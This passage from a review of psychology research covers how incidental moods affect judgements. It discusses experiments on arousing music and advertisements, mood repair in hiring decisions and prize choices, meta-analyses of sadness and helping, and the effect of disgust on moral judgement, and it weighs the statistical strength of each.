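The students in this experiment rated their own pleasure and arousal straight after the music, which could have stopped them relying on those feelings, since naming a feeling had that effect in the work by Keltner, Locke and Audrain. But the people in that work used specific emotion words, whereas Gorn's students marked a point on a grid. Marking the grid may have changed the effect of pleasantness, but it did not remove the effect of arousal.

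That effect was the main finding. Students rated the happy family 0.92 points above the orphan after calm music and 1.56 points above after lively music. The p-value for this increase in the gap was just under .05. Most of the increase came from the happy family, whose rating rose from 3.94 to 4.41. The orphan's rating fell from 3.02 to 2.85, but this drop was not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that lively music helps a cheerful advertisement than that it harms a sad one. Still, if lively music simply made people generous, the orphan's rating should have risen too.

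In the earlier formula, valence adds to the feeling from the target and arousal multiplies it, so T + M becomes kT + M, where k is larger when people are aroused. If T is 2 for the family and −2 for the orphan, the gap between them is 4 when k is 1 and 6 when k is 1.5. When T is 0, k has no effect, so arousal should not affect judgements of a perfectly neutral object. Neither experiment tested this prediction, because the ambiguous advertisement appeared only in the first, where all the music was arousing.

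### Misread arousal

In 1971, Dolf Zillmann proposed an explanation for why arousal multiplies a feeling, which he called excitation transfer. Arousal fades slowly and feels much the same whatever caused it. Someone who meets an attractive stranger just after running upstairs may take her pounding heart as part of her response to him. In a 1981 experiment by White, Fishbein and Rutstein, men who had been exercising, or who had been exposed to emotional material, liked an attractive woman more and an unattractive woman less.

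The best evidence that people misread the arousal comes from timing. Schwarz and Clore describe experiments in which Zillmann had people exercise and then make judgements. Straight after the exercise, when people were most aroused, the arousal did not affect their judgements, presumably because they knew why their hearts were racing. It had an effect only after a delay, when some arousal remained but the exercise was no longer the obvious cause. Schwarz and Clore had found the same discounting with their odd room. They go further than Zillmann, because in other experiments people given false feedback about their arousal showed similar effects without being aroused. On this evidence, the effect depends on how aroused people think they are.

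Paulhus and Lim proposed a rival explanation in 1994, that arousal narrows attention. An aroused person forms a simpler impression, which is mostly about whether the thing is good or bad. Gorn and colleagues checked this by asking students to list their thoughts about the advertisement. Students who had heard lively music listed about as many thoughts as the others (3.21 against 3.16), and the share that were positive or negative was no larger. This is only weak evidence against narrowing, because a list of about three thoughts is a crude measure, and five minutes of music is mild compared with the caffeine, exercise and loud noise used in other studies of narrowed attention.

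Gorn and colleagues also compared the wording of the questions. If people misread their own arousal, the arousal should affect statements about themselves, such as "I like the ad", more than statements about the object, such as "the ad is good". Narrowed attention should affect both equally. The three statements beginning with "I" showed the effect of arousal (p-values of .03 to .05), the four beginning with "The ad" did not (.10 to .65), and the difference between the two sets was significant.

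This is a clever way to test for misattribution without deceiving anyone about the cause of a feeling, but the individual items fit the explanation less well than the averages do. Among the statements about the advertisement, "good" came closest to showing the effect, with a p-value of .10. Ratings of whether it was pleasant, enjoyable or fun to read hardly changed. Those statements are at least as much about the reader's feelings as "good" is, so a student who relied on her own arousal should have been more likely to do so when rating them. With differences this small, some of the ordering is probably noise, and the difference between the two sets may be too.

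### Three ways a clear tone could shut out a mood

Suppose that the tone of an object does matter as Isen and Shalker thought. Gorn and colleagues list three possible reasons.

Miniard and colleagues suggested the simplest explanation for why moods have less effect on judgements of clearly pleasant or unpleasant objects, which is that the object replaces the mood. Delicious peanut butter cheers up a gloomy person, who then has no gloom to mistake for a reaction to it. Another possibility is that the gloom remains but adds little to clear evidence. A person who can taste that the peanut butter is good doesn't need to ask how she feels in general. The third explanation, from Isen and Shalker, concerns memory. A mood brings matching thoughts to mind while people search for further information, which they do only when the object leaves them undecided.

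All three explanations predict that mood will matter less when the tone is clear, so repeating the experiments with more people would not show which is right. Two changes to the experiments could help. The first is to show an ambiguous advertisement immediately after the clear one. If the clear one has replaced the mood, the music should no longer affect how people judge the ambiguous one. Moods also fade with time, so a comparison group would have to spend the same few seconds looking at something dull. The second is to make people search, perhaps by having them write down several reasons before they rate the clear advertisement, because the three explanations then make different predictions about the effect of the music.

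| Explanation | Ambiguous advertisement shown next | Clear advertisement after listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The object replaces the mood | No effect | No effect |
| The mood adds little to clear evidence | Effect | Little or no effect |
| Nobody searches for more information | Effect | Effect |

Gorn's second experiment is slight evidence against replacement. Arousal from the music affected how students rated the advertisements, so looking at the picture can't have erased everything they already felt. But a picture may change how pleasant people feel faster than it changes how activated they are.

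### Five tones and a sad film

A more recent experiment provides better evidence on both points. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, avoided words and pictures because these already have emotional associations that differ from person to person. They taught Chinese students that one tone meant a chance to win one yuan and another, higher or lower in pitch, meant a risk of losing one. The students pressed a button to show which kind they had heard. Then 53 of them watched four minutes of a film in which a mother has to choose which of her two children to save after an earthquake, and another 53 watched a documentary about restoring museum pieces. Afterwards they heard the two tones again, mixed with three new ones between them in pitch, and judged whether each meant reward or punishment.

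The middle tone was equally close to both trained tones, so its sound didn't favor either answer. Lin and colleagues scored each tone by subtracting the share of "punishment" answers from the share of "reward" answers. The middle tone scored 0.11 after the documentary and −0.21 after the sad film. If the students always answered, they chose "reward" about 56% of the time in a neutral mood and 40% in a sad one. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the other four tones.

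This result is statistically much stronger than the one with the advertisements, with a p-value below .001 for the middle tone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not preregister the study, and they added 53 participants after reviewers' comments, but neither fact is likely to explain a difference this large.

The pattern across tones is harder to interpret because the task has only two answers. A slight influence can change many of a person's answers when she is torn between the two, but few when she is nearly certain. In the logistic model, a standard model of such choices, an influence that lowers "reward" answers from 56% to 40% lowers them from 95% to only about 91%. Some of the difference between clear and ambiguous tones would therefore appear even if sadness influenced every judgement equally strongly.

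Lin and colleagues also recorded activity in the muscles people use to smile and frown. When sad students heard the tone that meant a reward, their smiling muscles responded less than other students' did, but they identified the tone just as accurately. If the muscle activity reflects pleasure, the sad students enjoyed the tone less, so this clear and welcome signal had not replaced their sadness. Their accuracy is what one would expect if a mood adds little to clear evidence. This result doesn't count against the memory explanation, because people don't need to search for associations to recognise a tone they have just learned.

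A third group of 27 students had symptoms of depression before the experiment and watched the documentary. They were as pessimistic as the sad group about the middle tone, and also judged the tone nearest to the rewarding one more negatively. A lasting low mood may therefore affect judgements that a sad film does not. But these students were not randomly assigned to their group, and they were also more anxious than the others.

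### Forgas's four ways of judging

Joseph Forgas tried to bring such findings together in his Affect Infusion Model (1995). Infusion is his term for feelings entering and colouring a judgement. The model distinguishes ways of judging by how much effort they take and by whether people search openly for information or already know what they are looking for (Nutt, 2008, *Mood and Memory*).

| Way of judging | Effort | Search | Example | Effect of mood |
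|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Low | Closed | Repeating a settled opinion of a familiar brand | None |
| Motivated | High | Closed | Choosing an answer that will not offend | None, or the reverse of the mood |
| Heuristic | Low | Open | Asking "How do I feel about it?" | Congruent, because people misread the mood |
| Substantive | High | Open | Working out what to make of an unusual stranger | Congruent, because the mood affects what comes to mind |

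Which of these strategies people use depends on the object (how familiar, typical or complex it is), on the person (her goals, her mood and how much the matter concerns her) and on the situation, such as whether others will scrutinise the answer. Forgas assumes that people put in no more effort than they need to. Trying to repair a bad mood counts as motivated judging.

The model thus applies one of the older theories, feelings-as-information, to quick judgements and the other, mood-congruent recall, to slow ones. Advertisements with a clear emotional tone don't quite fit any of the four rows. The insurance company was fictitious, so the students had no settled opinion of it to repeat. Gorn and colleagues suggest that the happy family gave them a ready answer, as a settled opinion would have. Their suggestion is a natural extension of the model but is not part of Forgas's original version.

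Forgas's most distinctive prediction is that thinking harder can make a mood matter more. A person who thinks at length about an unusual case draws on more memories, so her mood can affect more of what she recalls. According to *The role of affect in social thinking and interpersonal behaviour*, mood had stronger effects in several of Forgas's experiments when people thought more extensively. The effects were also stronger for complex and serious events, and when people judged peripheral parts of themselves that they rarely think about. Feelings-as-information suggests the opposite in most cases, because longer thought usually turns up better evidence than a mood. This fits the finding that people rely more on their feelings when time is short.

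The model can accommodate both results. Researchers can attribute a larger effect in hurried people to heuristic judgement, a larger effect in careful people to substantive judgement, and no effect to a settled opinion or a goal. They can refute the model only with separate evidence of how people reached their judgements. Forgas used the time people took and what they remembered afterwards, but critics including Isen were not persuaded that these measures show how people judged. Combining time with source attribution would be a sharper test. Telling people that the music may have affected their mood should remove its effect on quick judgements but not on slow ones.

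An objection to Bower's network also applies to the memory half of the model. If sadness is linked to all of a person's unhappy memories, the activation must spread over thousands of them, and each should receive almost none. Forgas replied that a mood selects among ideas that something else has already brought to mind. This makes the theory more believable, although, as Nutt points out, the original network model does not include that claim.

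Nutt found 24 experimental papers published since 2000 that tested the model, and all but three supported it. This record is less impressive than it looks, because even if every prediction were right, studies with a 50% chance of detecting their effects would have succeeded only about 12 times in 24. Either these studies had unusually high statistical power for the field, or some that failed to support the model went unpublished. Critics also complained that the model is unclear about what stops a mood from affecting a judgement, especially when the judgement is motivated, and Forgas partly accepted this.

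### Five conditions

In *When do people rely on affective and cognitive feelings in judgment?*, Greifeneder, Bless and Pham (2011) reviewed the conditions under which people had relied more or less on their feelings in earlier experiments. They grouped these conditions under five headings: how noticeable the feeling is, whether it seems to come from the object, whether it seems relevant to the question, how easily the judgement can be swayed, and how intensively the person is thinking. People relied on a quite different kind of feeling, the sense of how easily examples come to mind, under much the same conditions.

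This list is less ambitious than Forgas's model but more useful for comparing experiments, because most experiments change one condition at a time. The story about the odd room changed whether students thought their sadness came from their lives. Asking "Do I like it?" rather than "Is it good?" makes a feeling seem more relevant. Judgements of an ambiguous photograph are easier to sway. An experiment that varied two conditions together could show whether they act separately. For instance, if an ambiguous photograph and the wording "I like" each strengthen the effect of a mood, the experiment could test whether the wording still does so when the photograph is unambiguous.

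### A poor sad story

In all these cases, a good mood should make the object look better, if mood has any effect. Martin, Abend and colleagues (1997), in *How would I feel if...?*, reported three experiments on when a good mood does not have this effect. They proposed that people ask how they would feel if the object had its intended effect, such as amused by a comedy or tearful after a tearjerker. Someone who still feels happy after a sad story would therefore conclude that it was a poor sad story, and her good mood would lower her rating.

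In the contrast effect described earlier, a good mood makes a comedy seem worse. Martin and colleagues' account instead predicts that a good mood makes a comedy seem better, because comedies are meant to make people happy, and that only a sad story seems worse. An experiment that includes both kinds of story can therefore distinguish between the two accounts.

Schwarz and Clore think that the reversal leaves their theory intact. In their view, a happy reader still takes her feeling as a response to the story, but she is now judging how sad the story is, and a story that makes people happy fails by that criterion. If so, the reversal should disappear when readers learn that their happiness came from somewhere else. Mood-congruent recall has more difficulty explaining the reversal, because a happy reader should think of pleasant things about the story and rate it more highly.

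The reversal also bears on why a clear tone might shut out a mood. A sad story has a clear tone, yet the reader's earlier mood still affected her verdict, so the story can't have completely replaced that mood. It seems more likely that asking people how well something stirs the feelings makes them consult their own, even when the tone is obvious.

It also suggests another way to read the null result for the orphan. That advertisement was meant to upset people, and in a pretest 20 people who had listened to neutral music rated it about as highly as the happy family advertisement (4.88 and 5.02). If some students in the main experiment judged it by how pleasant it was and others by how well it upset them, pleasant music would have raised some ratings and lowered others, leaving the average unchanged. Most of the questions were about liking and enjoyment, so this is probably not the whole explanation.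 But "the ad is good" lets readers choose their own criterion, and an experimenter needs to know which one they used to tell how mood affected their answers.

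## Job candidates and prizes: when the judgement matters to the judge

People judging the same thing can have different amounts at stake. A manager choosing a salesperson will have to work with whoever is hired, but a stranger asked for an opinion of the candidate will not. Psychologists use the term self-relevance for how much the thing judged, or the outcome of the judgement, matters to the judge's own life or role. Some psychologists have proposed that when self-relevance is high, a bad mood stops making judgements harsher and may even make them kinder. There is reasonable evidence that the effect fades, but weaker evidence that it reverses.

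### The wish to feel better

Mood regulation means thinking or acting to improve or keep one's mood. A gloomy person might ring a friend, buy herself a treat or think about a good holiday. If being generous to somebody would also cheer her up, she has a motive to be generous, whereas mood congruence predicts that she will judge harshly.

The two explanations usually make the same prediction about people who feel good. A happy person will judge kindly whether her mood colours her judgement or she wants to stay happy. There are exceptions. A textbook published by BCcampus cites research in which even people in good moods were likely to refuse to help when helping would spoil the mood. But in most experiments, the comparison that helps distinguish the explanations is between sad people and people in a neutral mood.

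Some of the best evidence for mood regulation comes from experiments in which people are led to think that trying to change their mood is pointless. *Reconciling Mood Congruency and Mood Regulation*, an undated manuscript by Kivetz and Kivetz whose newest references are from 2004, describes one by Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini. Sad people normally helped more than people in a neutral mood, but not if they had taken a pill that supposedly kept their mood from changing for a while. In 2001, Tice and colleagues got a similar result with a "mood-freezing" aromatherapy, which made upset people less inclined to seek immediate pleasure.

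The earlier formula gave the bias from a mood as wM, where M is the incidental feeling and w is the weight the judge gives to feelings. To allow for regulation, let R be the shift that comes from wanting to feel better, so that

bias = wM + R

With w = 0.3 and M = −2, the mood lowers a rating by 0.6. If R is 1, the person's rating ends up 0.4 higher than usual. If R is 0.6, the two influences cancel, and an experimenter would find no effect of mood. The pill should remove R and leave the −0.6, which means that sad people who took it should have helped less than people in a neutral mood. Kivetz and Kivetz report only that the difference disappeared. Perhaps wM was close to zero in that experiment, or the experiment was too small to detect its effect.

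### Close and distant consequences

Kivetz and Kivetz wanted to explain why bad moods bias people's responses in some studies, while in others people resist this influence. They propose that the result depends on psychological distance, or how remote the consequences of a response seem. Consequences seem more remote when they are imaginary, delayed, unlikely or of little concern to the person.

On their account, people making a choice imagine the outcome, and this makes them feel slightly better or worse. The researchers call this affective feedback. When the outcome is close, the feedback is strong, and a sad person notices that one option would cheer her up. When it is distant, neither option affects her feelings much, so she has no reason to use the choice to improve her mood, and her mood biases her response in the usual way.

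In a 1976 study by Cialdini and Kenrick, sadness made young children less generous and older children more generous. The explanation was that only the older children had learned to enjoy being generous, so only they could relieve their sadness by helping.

### A salesman, a lawyer and 308 travellers

The manuscript's fifth experiment comes closest to testing judgements rather than choices of treats. The experimenter approached 308 people waiting alone for domestic flights at a large airport, at times when managers were likely to be travelling. Participants first completed what looked like a psychology department's study of pictures. They looked at four pairs of photographs and briefly explained what each one showed. The sad group said which photograph in each pair told the sadder story. The happy group saw happy photographs and chose the happier story, and the neutral group chose the more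 modern one.

They then filled in a questionnaire from a business school, printed on different paper in a different font. In the first scenario, they imagined that they needed another salesperson and were considering Steve, who was experienced, hard-working and independent, but somewhat ill-tempered and not always good at accepting authority. Steve had also mentioned that he really needed the job because he was supporting his parents. In the second, they imagined that they were executives considering Mark, a lawyer who was persuasive and a good negotiator but had little experience and was only an average writer.

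Participants decided whether to hire each man, then said whether their own job was defined as managerial. In a separate check with 112 travellers, 82% of managers hired people as part of their work, compared with 24% of non-managers, so the question was a fair guide to who hires people. The table gives the percentage of participants who would have hired each candidate.

| Mood | Steve, non-managers | Steve, managers | Mark, non-managers | Mark, managers |
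|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 30% | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| Neutral | 59% | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| Happy | 57% | 48% | 91% | 90% |

Sad non-managers were much less willing to hire either man than non-managers in a neutral mood. Sad managers were more willing to hire Steve than managers in a neutral mood, and slightly more willing to hire Mark, though the difference for Mark could easily be due to chance. The interaction between sadness and being a manager was significant for both Steve (p = 0.004) and Mark (p = 0.03), but the same people judged both candidates, so the two results are not independent.

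Kivetz and Kivetz do not say how many participants were managers, but their test statistics imply roughly 220 managers and 85 non-managers. That leaves only about 28 non-managers in each mood, so the fall from 59% to 30% is a difference of about eight people. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 54 points for this fall and about 1 to 33 points for the managers' 17-point rise. Sadness clearly seems to have affected the two groups differently, but the size of either effect is very uncertain.

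Earlier research on impressions of other people had often found stronger effects from good moods than from bad ones. Here the non-managers showed the opposite pattern, since happiness hardly changed their decisions. Happiness could not have helped Mark much, because 90% of those in a neutral mood already wanted to hire him, but that does not explain the result for Steve.

### What made the managers different

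The experimenter assigned moods at random, so sadness probably did cause the differences within each group. But the experimenter didn't randomly assign who was a manager, and managers were probably older and better paid than the other travellers. More of them may also have been on business trips. Any of these differences might change how a person responds to sad photographs.

The most obvious alternative explanation is experience. A manager who has interviewed fifty salespeople may have a rule about bad tempers that applies in any mood. This would explain why sadness did not make managers harsher, but not why it made them kinder. The case for mood repair therefore depends on sad managers being kinder, and that effect was significant only in the answers about Steve.

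The details of the two scenarios may explain why. Hiring Steve would be a kindness because it would help his parents, while Mark's scenario mentions no such need. A sad manager who wanted to feel better therefore had more reason to hire Steve. That fits mood repair rather well, but it also suggests that sadness may not have changed what managers thought of Steve's abilities. They might have thought him just as difficult and hired him anyway. The questionnaire asked for a decision but not a rating of the candidate, so we cannot tell whether their judgement of him changed.

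Happy managers were also more willing to hire than managers in a neutral mood, by 13 points for Steve and 15 for Mark. Kivetz and Kivetz expected this, because happy people want to keep their good mood. But a strong feeling, good or bad, might instead distract managers from the standards they normally apply. In a neutral mood, managers were stricter than non-managers about both candidates, and both good and bad moods brought managers' decisions closer to those of non-managers in a neutral mood. The fake pill could distinguish between the two explanations, because people who believe their mood is fixed have no reason to repair it but are just as distracted.

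Another improvement would be to assign self-relevance at random, for example by having half the participants expect to spend the afternoon working with the person they choose. Kivetz and Kivetz cite experiments of roughly this kind by Forgas, in which people chose a partner for a later task. Sadness made them prefer a pleasant partner to a competent one when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for others. This looks like mood repair, but it is also compatible with Schwarz's claim that people rely on their feelings more when they choose for themselves, because someone consulting her feelings may give more weight to how pleasant her partner will be.

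### Massages, chocolates and wine

In the first four experiments, people chose between a luxury and a necessity. Kivetz and Kivetz reasoned that a luxury can repair a bad mood, while a necessity fits a bad mood because it is meant to prevent something bad rather than add something good. They therefore predicted that sad people would choose more luxuries than people in a neutral mood when the outcome was close, and fewer when it was distant. The table shows the percentage who chose the luxury, first in a neutral mood and then in a sad mood.

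| Experiment | Choice | Distant outcome | Close outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Massage or groceries | Imaginary lottery: 51, 31 | Real lottery: 29, 47 |
| 2 | Chocolates or batteries | Reward for a future study: 74, 60 | Reward for this study: 60, 77 |
| 3 (first part) | Massage or groceries | Imaginary lottery: 48, 25 | Real lottery: 29, 48 |
| 3 (second part) | Chocolates or batteries | Reward for a future study: 65, 58 | Reward for this study: 9, 56 |
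| 4 | Wine or petrol | 1% chance of winning: 32, 24 | 33% chance of winning: 21, 40 |

All ten differences are in the predicted direction. Sad people chose the luxury less often when the outcome was distant, by 14 points on average, and more often when it was close, by 24 points. However, Kivetz and Kivetz used one-tailed tests. On the usual two-tailed test, only one of the ten differences is significant. That difference depends on the neutral group in which just 9% chose chocolates, and given the size of the experiment, 9% must be one or two students.

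The interaction tests are more relevant, because the proposal is about the difference between close and distant outcomes. Their p-values were about 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.09. Each result is weak evidence on its own, but chance would very rarely produce five like these, so together they are strong evidence if Kivetz and Kivetz ran no other experiments.

The five interaction tests and the one for Steve have z-scores between 1.7 and 2.9, which is an unusually narrow range. A z-score measures how many standard errors a result is from zero. Even if the true effect is equally strong in all the experiments, the z-scores of independent experiments should vary with a standard deviation of about 1, and six of them would be this close together only about three times in a hundred. This can happen when researchers leave out weaker results, but it can also happen by luck.

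The third experiment has a different problem. Kivetz and Kivetz measured people's existing moods rather than inducing them, then divided the participants into three equal groups by mood. In the first part, the "negative" group averaged 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is exactly neutral, while the "neutral" group averaged 5.3. The experiment thus compared people in an indifferent mood with people in a fairly good one, so it provides little evidence about sadness.

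The real lottery could not have cheered anyone up quickly, because the chance of winning was 1 in 100 and participants had to look up the result later on a website. If they repaired their moods at all, they must have done so by imagining the massage. Another possibility is that sad people felt entitled to a treat. Ran Kivetz had found in earlier work with Itamar Simonson that guilt makes people less willing to choose a luxury when the outcome is close. Feeling entitled would reduce that guilt, whether or not people expected the treat to improve their mood.

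In the fourth experiment, Kivetz and Kivetz looked at how much the prize mattered to each person. Among people with a 33% chance of winning, those who often drank red wine chose it much more often when sad than when in a neutral mood (72% against 27%). Those who seldom drank it chose it slightly less often when sad (6% against 17%). This fits the proposal, because a bottle of wine offers little comfort to someone who seldom drinks it. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and the questions about wine came after the choice, so the choice may have affected the answers.

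Even if every result is sound, choosing a prize is different from judging a fact. A sad traveller who prefers groceries to a massage may just want to stay at home, without having concluded that the massage would be unpleasant or that her life is going badly. A person can also eat a chocolate to feel better without believing anything false. But to feel better by persuading herself that her town would not flood, she would have to believe something because it was comforting, which is presumably harder when she is looking at the flood maps.

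### The audit of construal-level research

The idea that different forms of distance are interchangeable comes from Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. For example, people think of a holiday next year as "a rest", but when the holiday is tomorrow they think about packing a suitcase and catching a train at 7.40.

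This theory has replicated poorly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a conference in Budapest in June 2025, describes replications of 20 randomly sampled published studies. The replications had samples two and a half times as large as the originals, with 6,513 participants in total. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate, and the average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10, or a Cohen's d of less than about 0.2.

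The audit weakens one step in Kivetz and Kivetz's argument. They argue that imagining a real massage would comfort a sad person but imagining a hypothetical one would not, largely because people picture distant outcomes more abstractly and less emotionally. If distance has little effect on how abstractly people think, that explanation loses much of its support. So does the assumption that delay, low odds and unreality all work in the same way and can make up for one another.

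That assumption also makes the proposal hard to refute. A real 1% chance of a massage counts as close in the first experiment, and so does an imaginary 33% chance of wine in the fourth. The hiring decisions were imaginary for everyone, yet they count as close for managers. Kivetz and Kivetz make the testable prediction that repair will become more likely as distance shrinks, but they don't predict how close an outcome must be before repair outweighs the mood.

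The audit does not undermine other parts of the proposal. Sad people may well try to cheer themselves up, and the experiments with fake pills do not depend on any theory of abstract thinking. A sad person gets more comfort from a treat she can have than from one she can't, and we don't need a theory of distance to see that. The audit also doesn't affect the results about Steve and Mark, since Kivetz and Kivetz measured hiring choices, not how abstractly anyone thought. But it is a warning about the strength of evidence from experiments of this size, in a closely related field and from the same period.

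### Seventy-eight earlier studies

Kivetz and Kivetz also checked whether self-relevance could explain the conflict in the earlier research. Two psychology students searched for experiments since 1970 that had clearly found either mood congruence or mood regulation. Two others, who did not know the hypothesis, read each study's methods and decided whether its task was relevant to the participants. They agreed on 91% of the studies. The task was self-relevant in 38 of the 40 studies that found mood regulation and in 15 of the 38 that found mood congruence.

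Of the 25 studies with tasks of little personal relevance, 23 (92%) found congruence. Of the 53 with self-relevant tasks, 38 (72%) found regulation and the other 15 found congruence. A researcher can therefore expect congruence on a task of low relevance with more confidence than regulation on a self-relevant one. Schwarz and Clore's sad students, for example, gave low answers when asked how satisfied they were with their own lives, though few questions are more self-relevant.

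These percentages cover only studies that found a clear effect of one kind or the other, because the search excluded null results. A study would tend to find a null result if the two influences cancelled out or mood had no effect. Many of the self-relevant tasks also involved rewarding oneself or remembering one's own past, while the others included evaluating objects or imaginary people and estimating the likelihood of events with no personal importance. People can easily cheer themselves up by eating a chocolate or remembering a birthday, but not by estimating how many people tornadoes kill. The kind of effect may therefore depend on whether the task offers relief from a bad mood, which self-relevant tasks tend to do, rather than on self-relevance itself.

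### A settled opinion or an opposing motive

Beliefs about oneself can test whether moods bias judgements that matter to the judge, because people care about their own character. Constantine Sedikides reported in 1995 that moods biased people's peripheral beliefs about themselves, the ones they hold less firmly and consider less important, but not their central ones. Someone who has always thought of herself as honest would still think so on a gloomy day, but she might be less sure that she is a good dancer. In *Affective influences on the self-concept*, Sedikides and Green (2001) accordingly qualify the principle of mood congruence for beliefs about the self.

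Sedikides found that sad people did not describe their central traits more favourably than people in a neutral mood did. They should have done so if self-relevance were enough to cause mood repair. A simpler explanation is that people retrieve answers they already have about their central traits but have to work out answers about peripheral ones, and mood can influence an answer while they are working it out.

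A judgement may fail to follow a mood because the judge has a settled opinion or an opposing motive. Forgas's Affect Infusion Model includes both, as direct access and motivated processing respectively. In the formula, a settled opinion makes wM and R zero, while a motive adds an R that opposes wM, so only a motive can reverse the mood's effect. But either could explain why a study finds no effect, because R may happen to cancel wM.

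One way to tell mood repair from the retrieval of a settled opinion is to persuade people that their mood cannot change. People who were repairing their mood should then lose the motive and judge more gloomily, while people who were retrieving an opinion should judge as before. Novelty should also matter, because a person can have a motive to judge something favourably the first time she encounters it but can't yet have a settled opinion about it. The managers had never heard of Steve, though they may well have had settled opinions about people like him.

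Timing is another clue, because retrieving an opinion takes a moment, while cheering oneself up may take several minutes. A sad person might therefore start with gloomy thoughts and only later replace them. *Incongruent effects of sad mood on self-conception valence: It's a matter of time* links the reversal of a sad mood's effect on self-views to the passage of time. Settled opinions would not easily explain such a change during a single sitting, because they should stay the same throughout. The change could also mean that the sad mood was wearing off, but then people's views of themselves should return to normal rather than become unusually favourable.

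Moods of any kind should have little influence on an experienced manager with settled standards. A manager who is trying to improve her mood makes a different mistake from a gloomy stranger, but her mood still affects whom she hires.

### Sadness and helping others

Researchers have studied mood repair most often through helping, because helping someone reliably makes people feel better about themselves. Sad people should help more than others if they mainly want relief, but less if they mainly see the world more bleakly. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of helping, sharing and similar behaviour, begins by noting that the effects have been inconsistent across studies. This inconsistency is a problem for the simplest version of mood repair, in which people who feel bad help whenever they get the chance. It fits the idea that repair depends on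 the circumstances, but also many other theories.

A second meta-analysis from 2025, Fan and Cheng's *A Three-Level Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Sadness and Prosocial Behavior*, combined 41 studies with 10,173 participants. Sadness went with slightly more helpful behaviour, with a correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18), or a Cohen's d of about 0.26. Individual results varied widely. The table accompanying the journal version lists a correlation of −0.46 from 60 primary-school children and one of 0.64 from 52 young adults. The correlation differed significantly with the participants' stage of development, as Cialdini and Kenrick's work with children would suggest.

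The direction of the average favours repair over congruence, and the experiments Fan and Cheng included had neutral control groups, which provide the relevant comparison. But their analysis covers more than incidental mood. It combines sadness induced in a laboratory with sadness as a lasting trait, and their search also included personal distress, which people may feel because they are watching someone suffer. A person who helps a crying child because the child upsets her is responding to an integral feeling. Fan and Cheng also mention other reasons sadness might lead to helping, including empathy and the wish to regain a sense of control.

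They conclude from a p-curve, which shows how the significant p-values are distributed, that publication bias did not produce the result. A p-curve can show that at least some of the significant findings reflect real effects, but it can't rule out that journals rejected other studies in which sadness made no difference. The true average may therefore be smaller than 0.13.

Guilt may provide a clearer example of repair than sadness. *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping* cites research in which people helped more when they felt guilty about something unrelated to the person in need. A theory based on valence alone predicts that they would help less, because guilt is unpleasant. Guilt is a special case, though, because it comes with the idea that doing something good will relieve it.

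Studies of helping also don't show how people judge those they help. A man who feels guilty and gives money to a beggar may still think the beggar is lazy, and feeling bad may make him more likely to think so. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask him what he thinks of the beggar as well as record whether he gives.

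## Disgust and the judged wrongness of other people's acts

To study how feelings affect judgements of others, psychologists have asked people to rate how wrong various acts are. They have studied disgust more than any other feeling. The claim is that a bad smell, a dirty desk or a bitter drink makes people condemn unrelated acts more severely. Philosophers also took an interest, because this seemed to show that moral judgements depend more on feeling than on reasoning.

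Disgust is better suited than anger to testing whether an unrelated feeling affects moral judgement. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, point out that anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done wrong, and that thought alone could make a judgement harsher. Rotting food disgusts people even when nobody is to blame for it. Landy and Goodwin use "amplification" for the main claim, that unrelated disgust makes a wrong act seem worse. A stronger claim, moralisation, is that disgust makes even an innocent act seem wrong.

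The usual explanation, called feelings-as-information, is that people mistake the source of their disgust. Someone who smells something foul while reading about a shoplifter, for example, takes the disgust as a reaction to the shoplifter. *Scents of right and wrong*, a study of adults and preschool children, gives this explanation and adds that smells reach the brain regions involved in emotion by an unusually direct route.

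### A smelly bin and a greasy desk

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan (2008) reported four experiments in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*. In the first, people filled in a questionnaire while standing next to a bin that the experimenters had left clean, sprayed lightly with a novelty "fart spray", or sprayed heavily. Participants rated four acts, including sex between first cousins, on a seven-point scale where lower numbers meant stronger condemnation. The average rating was 3.75 beside the clean bin, 3.15 with the faint smell and 3.18 with the strong one.

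The strong smell had no more effect than the faint one. This may be because people noticed the strong smell and discounted their disgust, or because the smell mattered little. May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, adds that the effect was significant for only two of the four acts when the smell was faint, and for only one when it was strong. All three averages were also on the same side of the midpoint, so disgust did not turn approval into disapproval. For comparison, May cites an experiment in which people rated an act 8.70 out of 10 for wrongness when the text was harder to read than the stories before it, and 7.54 when it was easier. If that result is sound, a smell may affect moral judgements about as much as how easy the text is to read.

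In the other three experiments, people sat at a greasy desk with old food around it, wrote about a disgusting experience, or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. In these, disgust made judgements harsher only among people who said they readily noticed bodily sensations, such as a dry mouth.

Disgust may not have been responsible even there. Landy and Goodwin note that a dirty desk could make people angry with the experimenter, and that the film could make them disapprove of the addict. In the fourth experiment, disgust and sadness had different effects, which counts against a general effect of feeling bad. But in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and those with a hand in ice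 water judged most severely.

### A bitter drink

A 2011 experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found a much larger effect. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) describes that experiment and reports a replication. Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people water, berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive aid, under the pretext of studying how moving an arm affects thinking. Participants rated the wrongness of six acts from 0 to 100. The acts included a man eating his dead dog, a politician taking bribes and a lawyer looking for clients in an emergency room.

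The experimenters excluded the three people who guessed the hypothesis. The 15 participants who drank bitters judged the acts more harshly than the 21 who drank water (d = 1.09) and the 18 who drank punch (d = 1.22). The effect size was d = 2.21 among the 19 conservatives in the sample and d = 0.74 among liberals, for whom the effect was not statistically significant.

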